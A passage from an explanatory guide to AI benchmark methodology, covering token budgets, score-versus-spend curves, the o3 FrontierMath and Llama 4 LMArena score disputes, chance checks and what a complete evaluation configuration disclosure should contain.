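A token limit that looks generous can still be too low for hard problems at high effort. Hariri and colleagues allowed gpt-oss-20b 81,920 tokens per answer on 186 recent competition problems. At high effort, 16% of its answers reached the limit, while none did at low effort. The model still scored higher overall at high effort, but the limit probably lowered that score a little.

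Raising the limit usually adds fewer tokens than the new limit suggests, because a model stops when it has finished its answer. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew from 290 to 293 tokens and the score stayed about the same. It therefore makes sense to try a few limits on a sample of tasks and choose one that cuts off hardly any responses and above which the score no longer improves. But if the limit is part of the product being tested, a truncated answer should count as a failure. In either case, readers need to know both the limit and the share of responses that hit it.

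### What much larger budgets add

Short answers have a natural length, but an agent can go on working at a hard problem for as long as its budget allows. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much this helps by giving models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. They used three generations of model from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six worked in the same plain ReAct harness with compaction, at high effort or the nearest equivalent, on five benchmarks. (The paper also draws on two sets of cybersecurity tests.)

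In each run, a model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition, it received only confirmation that its answer "has been saved". In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. A second AI model ended the run if several submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. Each model had five runs per task in each condition.

These are the average gains across the six models, in percentage points, from the usual published budget to the largest one tested. The figure after each ± is the spread among the models.

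| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 15.5 ± 12.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
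| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields, and HealthBench contains medical conversations that an AI model marks against doctors' criteria. Across both conditions, the average gain was about 12 points on FrontierMath, about 12 on Humanity's Last Exam, and under 2 on the rest.

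The spreads on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are about as large as the gains, so some models improved a great deal and others hardly at all. The FrontierMath results also come from only 12 public problems, worth 8.3 points each, so the average gain amounts to solving one or two more problems. The newer models may have seen some of these problems in training. The result is good reason to suspect that a million tokens is too few for FrontierMath, but it doesn't reliably predict how much any particular model would gain.

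The small gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro apply only to testers who already use large token budgets. Published tests on these benchmarks limit time or the number of turns instead of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens and got ranges of 0.9 to 7.3 million for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. They measured the gains from the top of each range, so a tester at the bottom could gain much more from a larger budget.

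Extra submissions raised scores on every benchmark, including those where extra tokens did not. The average score rose by 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 on Terminal-Bench between the first submission and the best result. Most published tests that state a submission limit allow only one, so their scores aren't comparable with these even when the token budgets match.

Part of this gain comes from the scoring. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify which one, so the score amounts to pass@k within a single run. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

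Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submission added 9 points without feedback and 25 with it. The models mostly made many short attempts, and it took 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the improvement. People who ask expert questions seldom have someone at hand who already knows the answer and will keep rejecting wrong ones, so the gain with feedback overstates how much a larger budget would help them. Feedback is more realistic for programming, where tests can often show the model that its code is wrong. On SWE-Bench Pro, repeated submission added 13 points without feedback and 16 with it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

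McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget and were scored with pass@10. At the largest budget, ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by no more than 6 points on the other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A run can't solve a problem that takes millions of tokens if it gets only a tenth of them.

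The HealthBench figure is doubtful. In a check, the marking model scored about 17% of answers at least 0.2 too high, on a scale that runs to 1, and about as many at least 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which would be true of an average. But pass@10 counts a task as solved if any one of ten runs gets over the pass mark, so one score that is too high can be enough. Some of the 28-point gain is probably due to marking errors. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, since the same marking model wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers.

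Scores that level off at high token budgets also need careful interpretation. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended with tokens left over because the model kept submitting the same answer. A different harness might have prompted the model to try something new. On Terminal-Bench, more than a third of unsuccessful runs used up the budget, and all six models' scores were still rising at the limit.

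Readers often can't find out which limits a tester used. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 earlier reports on these benchmarks and found that 69% omitted the token budget, 56% omitted the number of runs per task, and 46% omitted the number of submissions allowed.

### Choosing a point on the curve

If a score depends on the budget, the full result is a curve of score against budget, and a tester who wants one number has to choose how to summarise it. METR compared the options in a note from July 2026. To illustrate why the choice matters, the table gives the share of tasks that each of two invented models solves in a single attempt.

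| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 15% |
| $1 | 52% | 35% |
| $10 | 58% | 55% |
| $100 | 60% | 75% |

Model A solves the easy tasks cheaply but then stops improving, while Model B starts slowly but keeps improving as spending rises. Their scores cross at about $15 per task. A benchmark with a limit of $1 would rank A first by 17 points, and one with a limit of $100 would rank B first by 15. Both rankings would be correct, but a reader who saw only one could not infer the other.

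METR's summaries give different answers for the same two models (estimates between the rows assume a straight line on a logarithmic scale of spending):

| Summary | Result for A and B | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed spend | A leads at $1, B at $100 | Scores are still rising at that spend |
| Score at the plateau | About 60% for A, none yet for B | The curve never levels off |
| Spend needed for a fixed score | For 50%, about $0.70 for A and $5.60 for B. For 70%, about $56 for B, while A never gets there | A model can't reach the score |
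| Returns to spending | The last tenfold increase adds 2 points for A and 20 for B | The gains follow no regular pattern |
| Cost-adjusted score | Depends on the value of a solved task | Nobody can agree on that value |

The cost-adjusted score subtracts spending from the value of the work, using the best budget for each model. If a solved task is worth $20, both models do best at $1. Model A's net value is then 0.52 × $20 − $1 = $9.40 per task, equivalent to solving 47% of the tasks for free, and B's equivalent is 30%. If a solved task is worth $1,000, A does best at $10 and B at $100, and their adjusted scores are 57% and 65%. This is the most useful summary for a buyer who knows what the work is worth, but it doesn't help anyone who has to publish a single ranking for all readers.

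METR also describes summaries that compare a model with people, such as the highest spend at which the model does at least as well as a person who costs the same. This measure suits tasks where AI does better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, which METR believes is still the usual pattern. If the model does better at every budget, the measure has no finite value, but the ratio of human to AI cost for the same result can still be used.

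A single fixed budget is reasonable when scores have levelled off by that point, as they seem to have for HealthBench. Testers sometimes deliberately choose a low budget because, with a larger one, every model would solve nearly everything and the scores would no longer separate them. When scores are still rising, it is better to publish them at several budgets, perhaps a factor of ten apart, and to use the same budgets for every model. This matters particularly when comparing old and new models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off early while the later ones generally kept improving, so a small budget would hide some of the progress between them.

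The budget on such a curve must include everything the tester paid for, including failed attempts and the selector. A user with a reliable check could spend $100 on a hundred $1 attempts by Model A instead of one long attempt by Model B. Whether this would beat B's 75% depends on why A fails. If A fails mostly by chance, a hundred attempts would solve nearly everything. If it fails mostly on tasks it can't do, the result would be little better than 52%. The table doesn't show which is true, because it gives only single-attempt averages.

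The points on the curve may also depend on how the tester obtained them. McFadyen and colleagues made long runs and recorded how many tasks each model had solved by the time it had used a given number of tokens. This is much cheaper than separate runs at every budget. But METR points out that an agent may approach a task differently if it expects to work for a week rather than a day, and that it is unclear how much this matters in practice. The score at one million tokens in a ten-million-token run may therefore be lower than the model would get if it were told it had only one million. A tester can check this by rerunning a sample of the tasks with the smaller limit and telling the model what the limit is.

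## Finding out why two scores under one name differ

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. When two scores under one name are this far apart, it helps to compare the configurations in a fixed order:

1. Weights: did both testers use the same snapshot, or did one have a preview, a customised version or a faulty host?
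2. Tasks: did both run the same version of the benchmark, and all of it?
3. Effort: did both request the same level, and did the server apply it?
4. Harness: did the model have the same prompts, tools and memory?
5. Attempts: did both allow the same number of attempts and tokens, and combine the answers by the same rule?
6. Grading: would each tester's grader have accepted the other's correct answers?
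7. Chance: is the gap bigger than two runs of one configuration would produce?

Weights and tasks come first because if either differs, the scores aren't comparable even when every other setting matches. Effort, harness and attempts explain many of the large gaps that remain. For example, the Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 disputes came from different sampling rules, and the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from the harness. Chance comes last because a gap small enough to be luck can still have a real cause. But checking for chance takes only a minute of arithmetic, so it makes sense to do it early if the gap is only a few points.

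At each step, the reader should separate what the testers stated from what outsiders inferred, and note what nobody disclosed.

### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI demonstrated o3, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored under 2% on FrontierMath, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it had used aggressive test-time compute settings (a lot of inference compute) but gave no figure. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported Epoch AI's much lower result for o3 and pointed out that both the model and the problem set had changed between the two tests. The older set had 180 problems. The newer private set has 290, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026).

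| Step | Known | Inferred | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI used a prerelease model in December | The released model may be weaker at mathematics | How the two differ |
| Tasks | 180 problems, then 290 | The newer set may be harder | Which problems o3 solved in December |
| Effort | OpenAI used a lot of compute | It used more than Epoch AI did | The effort level and token count |
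| Harness | Epoch AI used its own | OpenAI's was more powerful | OpenAI's prompts and tools |
| Attempts | Nothing definite | OpenAI may have combined several answers | The number of answers and the rule |
| Grading | A program can check the answers | It probably made little difference | Whether OpenAI used the same checker |
| Chance | The gap is about 15 points | It is too large to be luck | |

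The change of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. If the newer set still contained the older 180 problems, and every correct answer fell among them, o3's score on the older set would be 16%. Even if o3 had also solved the ten problems that Epoch AI has made public, and all ten came from the older set, the score would rise only to 22%. It could reach 25% only if Epoch AI had dropped several problems that o3 could solve.

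A similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, makes the harness and compute more plausible causes. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort, with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. Epoch AI got 11% at the same effort level in its own harness. Since OpenAI counted only first attempts, a vote among many answers can't explain the gap. As with o3, Epoch AI suggested that the cause could be a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or the difference in problems, and added, "We lack full insight into their methods."

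If o3-mini's score could differ threefold under the same name and effort label, Epoch AI's 10% for o3 is weak evidence that OpenAI released a worse model than it had demonstrated. The model did change, though, so several causes probably contributed to the difference in scores. Running the released o3 in OpenAI's December harness would help separate these causes, but only OpenAI could do that.

Some critics suspected another explanation, that OpenAI had trained on the benchmark's problems, because it had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI plans to withhold. Having the solutions is not evidence of training on them. Withholding 50 makes it possible to test for this, because a model trained on the other solutions should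 do noticeably worse on those 50 problems than on equally hard ones from the rest of the set.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI's December event also included results on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC Prize benchmark in which a model infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times the compute. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released version of o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

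When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the December one, with different weights. ARC Prize then began calling the earlier model "o3-preview". OpenAI also said that the released model accepts images and has been tuned for chat and other products, and that customers can't get as much compute as was used in December. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, but had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

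The semi-private task set was the same, so the fall from 75.7% to 41% comes from some mixture of the other changes. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3-preview without the ARC training, and its report gives the number of samples but not the rule for getting one answer from 1,024 samples.

The label "low" added to the confusion because it had two meanings. Willison's (2024) *Live blog* describes OpenAI's launch chart, which was headed "O3 series" and labelled 75.7% as "low" and 87.5% as "high". On that chart "low" meant less compute and fewer samples, but for the released model it is a reasoning effort setting. A search for "o3 low" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore turn up both 75.7% and 41%, each correct for its own configuration.

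ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at high effort, but got answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, of which 82% were correct. It kept the result off its leaderboard because too few tasks were answered. It also warned that the 82% was probably inflated, since runs with less compute tended to do worse on the missing tasks. Counting the missing tasks as failures lowers the score to about 30%. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Excluding those seven would have raised the score from 53% to 57%.

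### Missing and revised tasks

Two scores under one benchmark name can come from different task sets because one tester didn't run every problem. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the problems' software environments. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70.0%. On all 500 problems, its score would be 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing problems and 71.4% if it solved them all. A rival that scored 69% on the full set could therefore be ahead or behind.

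ARC Prize's experience with o3 is a reason not to assume that the missing problems were typical, since hard tasks may be the ones that time out or crash. If the missing problems were typical, the score on the full set would stay near 70%. The simplest remedy is to rescore both models on the tasks that both completed.

Benchmarks also change when their creators correct them. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the original 350 FrontierMath problems, of which 135 were corrected and 12 were removed. A model that gave the right answer to a faulty problem may have been marked wrong in version 1 and right in version 2, so its score could rise without any change to the model. Scores from the two versions are comparable only if someone regrades the old answers on the corrected problems, which won't work where a problem's wording changed.

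### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena and now just Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a model that leads another by D points should win this share of their contests:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 10 points corresponds to winning 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

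When Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", which put Maverick second on Arena's leaderboard. Arena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Different weights are the main explanation, and Meta's own announcement contained the evidence. Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Meta did not disclose what it had changed. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes with their prompts and answers. The model's replies in that sample were long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to please voters.

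The next four steps add little. Arena has no fixed task set, so the two versions faced different prompts and opponents, but with enough votes that should not lower a model's rank by 30 places. Maverick has no effort setting, and each vote compares one answer from each model. The harness also seems an unlikely cause, because users who tried the released model elsewhere with Meta's recommended system prompt still found it unlike the one on Arena.

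Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed uneven quality on hosts that had not finished setting up the new model. He also denied that Meta had trained on test sets. Hosting faults might have lowered some scores for the downloadable version, but they don't explain a rating that came from a different model.

Voters are the graders here, and Arena can adjust for the length and formatting of answers. With this "style control" on, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, so style accounts for part of its lead. The rest of the lead remains either because the adjustment misses some of the effect of style or because Meta's tuning also improved the content. Ranks exaggerate the difference between the two versions because many models have nearly the same rating.

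Grading had a clearer effect on another set of Llama 4 scores that week. Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which its marking program had previously rejected. Its overall index rose from 36 to 43 for Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, and from 49 to 50 for Maverick.

It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. A policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, limited the public leaderboard to models that people could download or use through an API or a service. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid testing customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder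 reported when he left the company.

In April 2025, Arena promised to tighten its policy. The version in Arena (2026) requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Recent entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also include the effort level in the model's name, as in "Claude Haiku 5.5 (High)".

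### Checking whether the gap could be chance

The standard error of a score measures how far it typically lands from the average over many similar tests. For a share p of n questions, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or about 3 percentage points. When two scores each have a standard error of 3 points, their difference has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. The gap between a score of 74% and one of 80% is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

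That calculation treats the two sets of questions as separate samples. If both systems answered the same questions, it is better to count the questions that only one system got right. A 6-point gap on 198 questions is a net difference of 12. If one system alone solved 21 and the other alone solved 9, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 36 and 24, it would happen about 16% of the time. Both cases can produce the same pair of scores, so others can make this check only if testers publish results for each question.

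Epoch AI's scores with gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI repeated the same implementation, so differences in prompt or temperature aren't needed to explain the range.

The gap for o3 on FrontierMath, by contrast, is too large to be luck. The standard error is 3.2 points for a score of 25% on 180 problems and 1.8 points for 10% on 290, which makes it 3.7 points for the difference. The 15-point gap is about four times that, and chance would produce one so large less than once in 10,000 comparisons. The calculation doesn't show which of the other causes is more likely.

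These checks are useful for discrepancies between versions of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that several scores had changed within hours. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so the scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. The standard error is about 6 points, so repeated runs could produce all three.

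Two other changes probably involved reasoning effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might change the score back because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize had measured 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high. OpenAI may have replaced the max-effort score with the best score at any effort level, which is the rule its post states.

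OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points" depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. Only the variation between runs is chance, because changing the checkpoint or harness changes the configuration. Outsiders can't check whether chance explains why Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, because the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

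### When a company publishes the best of many variants

The chance calculation assumes that the tester had only one score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering two million Arena votes and found that some companies had many. Meta tested 27 private variants before Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten. A company could then publish only the rating of the variant it preferred. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

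Singh and colleagues submitted the same checkpoint of a Cohere model to Arena twice to measure the role of luck. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct, so the 17-point difference isn't evidence of a fault in the ratings, but a company that can choose between the two scores will still publish 1069.

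The two sides disagree about how large this advantage can get. The paper's text reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but its summary box gives about 100 points from testing ten. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* objects to the simulation behind the 100-point claim because the researchers chose how much the variants' ratings would vary, and that choice determines the result. Arena simulated identical models and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

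A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the effect of luck alone. The best of 27 equally good variants should score about two standard errors too high. A 20-point margin of error implies a standard error of about 10, so the gain would be about 20 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 53% win rate. More votes would shrink that gain. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require real differences in how much voters like the variants. Cohere's researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, although some of that gap may be luck.

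Arena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the company then releases that model, but Meta didn't release the experimental Maverick. Arena also planned that if a provider had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the luck from the rating, but they don't show how many variants the company tried. Willison objected that Arena, in its first response, ignored the incentive to game the leaderboard when a company can keep its lower scores private.

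The same problem affects benchmarks with fixed questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested 394 score gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models. In 391 cases the gap was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming the developer had tested only one model.

If a lead does pass, a simple correction is to multiply its p-value (the probability of a lead at least that large by chance) by the number of variants tested. The top model on the older leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors ahead, which gives a p-value of 0.0045. The corrected value stays under the usual limit of 0.05 with up to 11 variants, but reaches 0.12 with 27. This correction is often too strict, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, which makes a large lead by chance less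 likely than it would be among independent variants. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen calculated, 27 related variants increased the required lead only as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. Outsiders seldom know how many variants a company tested or how similar they were, but they can work out how many would make a published lead unconvincing.

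## Writing a complete configuration disclosure

When Epoch AI got a much lower FrontierMath score for o3 than OpenAI had announced, outsiders had to guess which prompts, tools and sampling rule OpenAI had used. A configuration disclosure is a record of such settings that the tester publishes with the score. The tester can write down most of it in minutes during the test, but some of it can't be reconstructed a year later.

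### The fields

The table lists each field with an error that readers or other testers can make if it is missing. The last column shows which fields are the minimum for a headline figure and which belong to the fuller record needed to repeat the run.

| Group | Field | Error that its absence allows | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact name, snapshot or alias, and dates of the run | Readers take two sets of weights for one | Headline |
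| | Revision and numerical precision, for open weights | A compressed copy passes for the original | Repeat |
| Access | Host, interface and product version | The model gets the blame for a host's fault | Headline, unless it is the developer's own API |
| | Safeguards, and the number of refused or diverted tasks | Refusals look like inability, or another model's answers count | Headline, if any task triggered them |
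| | Who ran the test, who paid and who saw the results early | A company's own figure looks independent | Headline |
| Inference settings | Reasoning effort and any mode such as "pro" | One model's default competes with another's maximum | Headline |
| | Output cap, temperature and other sampling settings | Cut-off answers look like wrong ones | Repeat |
| | Serving software and version, for self-hosted models | A software default looks like a weakness of the weights | Repeat |
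| Harness | Name and version | The weights get the credit for the software | Headline |
| | Tools and internet access | Looked-up answers pass for solved problems | Headline |
| | Full prompts, and the handling of earlier reasoning and long histories | A model seems forgetful because the harness deleted its notes | Repeat |
| Budgets | Tokens, time, turns or money per attempt | Readers take the limit for the model's ceiling | Headline, for agents |
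| | Share of attempts that hit the limit | Nobody notices that the limit was too low | Repeat |
| | Attempts and submissions per task, and any feedback | Sixteen tries compete with one | Headline |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, subset and number of tasks run | Easier or corrected tasks look like progress | Headline |
| | Excluded tasks, altered tasks and option order | Dropping hard tasks raises the score unnoticed | Repeat |
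| Scoring | Rule that turns attempts into a score, with ties and fallbacks | A vote competes with a single answer | Headline |
| | Answer extraction and grader, with versions | Right answers in an unexpected format count as failures | Repeat |
| | Other settings and variants tried, and the reason for the choice | The best of many runs looks typical | Repeat |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error and how the tester calculated it | Readers take luck for a real difference | Headline |
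| | Result of every attempt at every task | Nobody else can check whether a gap is chance | Repeat |

The minimum disclosure takes a sentence or two for a test with single replies and no tools, because the harness is only a prompt and the budget is only an output cap. Agent tests need a slightly longer disclosure.

A blank entry can mean that the field doesn't apply, that the tester doesn't know the value, or that the tester won't disclose it, so each of these needs its own label. Temperature is a common example of a field that doesn't apply, since some models don't accept a temperature setting.

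### Evidence for the less obvious fields

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured how scores change with details that few people would think to report, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice test. (They are not the Sun and colleagues who compared effort levels.) They tested four open-weight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, averaging 64 answers to each question and changing one detail at a time. When they repeated a run without changing anything, scores moved by at most 1.4 percentage points, and usually by far less.

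| Detail changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Order of the options, or position of the right one (GPQA Diamond) | Mostly above 5 points |
| Copy of the dataset (AIME 2024 and 2025) | Up to 3.9 points |
| Instruction before or after the question (AIME) | Under 2 points |
| Model split across two chips instead of one | Under 2 points |

The copies of the AIME questions differ mainly in how they turn diagrams into text, and models usually did better with the full description. On GPQA Diamond, the models did best when the right answer was always option A, which is the default in some open-source testing software. A five-point difference on that benchmark is about ten of its 198 questions, and is larger than many of the gaps people use to rank models. Option order therefore deserves its own field. The position of the instruction matters less, and saving the full prompt records it anyway.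 The models tested were small ones from early 2025, and stronger models may well be less sensitive.

The program that extracts the answer from the model's text can matter far more. Verma scored the same saved Qwen3-8B responses to the 1,319 GSM8K problems with three different rules. Taking the last number in each response gave 90.4%. A stricter rule, which looked for a number after a set marker, gave 87.9%, and one that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

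For people who run open weights on their own computers, the list should also include the serving software. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues, who ran one model on the same mathematics problems in five serving programs and got scores that spanned 16.6 points. Some of the spread came from default settings that a tester could correct. Pape and colleagues also looked at 9,018 papers whose researchers had run language models locally. Only about 36% of the papers that came without code named the serving program.

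Hariri and colleagues argue that a test measures the whole inference protocol, from the prompt to the stopping rule, and that a report should specify all of it. For votes, they want the report to state how ties are broken and what happens when there is no valid answer. In the earlier example of a 16-sample vote, the tie rule alone could put the expected score anywhere from 23% to 35%.

The name of a scoring rule may not be enough either. Pass@80 requires at least one of 80 attempts to be right, while pass^80 requires all 80 to be right. In Hariri and colleagues' test, the same Qwen3 model scored 91.7% on pass@80 and 43.3% on pass^80. Adding "any of 80" or "all of 80" keeps readers from confusing the two.

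### Repeating a run

Hariri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. Exact replay means that a rerun produces the same text and score. Distributional reproducibility means that an independent rerun gives a statistically compatible score, even though the individual answers differ.

Outsiders can hardly ever replay a closed model exactly. NAAIMES notes that outputs vary even at temperature zero because of how the provider groups requests on its machines. Models with open weights are easier to control, but Verma found that changing one internal component of the serving software altered the text of 39% to 55% of responses. Exact replay requires the order and grouping of requests, the state of every cache and a copy of the software environment. This effort is worthwhile for finding a fault in the serving software. For most published scores, a compatible rerun is enough, provided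 that the tester says in advance how close the new result must be to the original.

A record for that purpose starts with the "Repeat" fields in the table. NAAIMES adds the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the testing code, and full logs of both the model's work and any AI grader's judgments. It also calls for testers to label each log as a debugging run, a practice run or the final test, so that readers can tell which log produced the published score. Testers should also keep a list of the settings they tried and dropped, according to NAAIMES.

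Verma recommends creating the record before the run and having a program reject it if a required field is empty or the model name is an alias that could later point to a different model. The tester can then replace the alias with a snapshot before the run starts.

### A worked disclosure

The model, company, harness and benchmark in this example are invented. A university group has tested Heron 2, a model from the company Northlake, on FixIt, a benchmark of software repair tasks.

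| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, snapshot `heron-2-2026-09-14`, closed weights. Run on 3 to 5 October 2026 |
| Access | Northlake's own API, ordinary customer account. Safeguards on. The API refused 6 of 360 attempts and diverted none |
| Tester | University group, which paid the list price ($2,140). Northlake saw the results two days early and asked for no changes |
| Inference settings | High effort, which every response confirmed. No pro mode. Output cap of 64,000 tokens per reply, which no reply reached. Temperature not adjustable. Precision and serving software unknown |
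| Harness | PlainLoop 0.9.2, commit `4e1c7a0`. Command line and file editor, no internet. Earlier reasoning retained, compaction at 150,000 tokens. Prompts in the linked record |
| Budgets | 2 million tokens per attempt, counting input, output and reasoning. No time limit. 14 attempts (3.9%) ran out. Three separate attempts per task, one submission each, no feedback |
| Tasks | FixIt 1.2, all 120 tasks, unaltered |
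| Scoring | An attempt succeeds if the repair passes every hidden test. The score is the average over attempts. Refusals and exhausted budgets count as failures |
| Settings tried | Medium and high effort on ten separate practice tasks, where high did better. No other full runs |
| Uncertainty | 223 of 360 attempts succeeded (61.9%). 95% interval of 55% to 69%, from the variation between tasks. 55 tasks solved three times, 22 twice, 14 once, 29 never |
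| Withheld | The hidden tests, to keep them out of training data |

The group could also have reported 75.8% from these 360 attempts by counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded (91 of 120), or 45.8% by requiring all three to succeed (55 of 120). The last line under "Uncertainty" gives the counts, so a reader can calculate either figure and compare it with a rival's score under the same rule.

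For a headline, the disclosure can be shortened to two sentences: "In our tests, Heron 2 (14 September snapshot, high effort, Northlake's API) solved 61.9% of the 120 tasks in FixIt 1.2, averaged over three attempts, with a 95% interval of 55% to 69%. It ran in PlainLoop 0.9.2 without internet access, with one submission and 2 million tokens per attempt, and we counted six refusals as failures." The payment and Northlake's early look at the results can go in a note below.

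Beside a bar in a chart, one line has to do:

`Heron 2 (2026-09-14), high effort, PlainLoop 0.9.2, 2M tokens, mean of 3`

The benchmark's version and the number of tasks go in the chart's title. Anything else that is the same for every bar can go there too. The interval becomes an error bar. If space is still short, the label should keep whatever differs between the bars, which in many charts is the effort level.

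*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning with conflicting arguments, comes close to complete disclosure. It reports separate scores for 42 configurations of 18 models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved 21.2% of the tasks at high effort, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b solved 12.4% at low effort and 29.0% at high. A chart that gave only the model names could have shown either one ahead, depending on the effort settings used.

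### What existing standards require and omit

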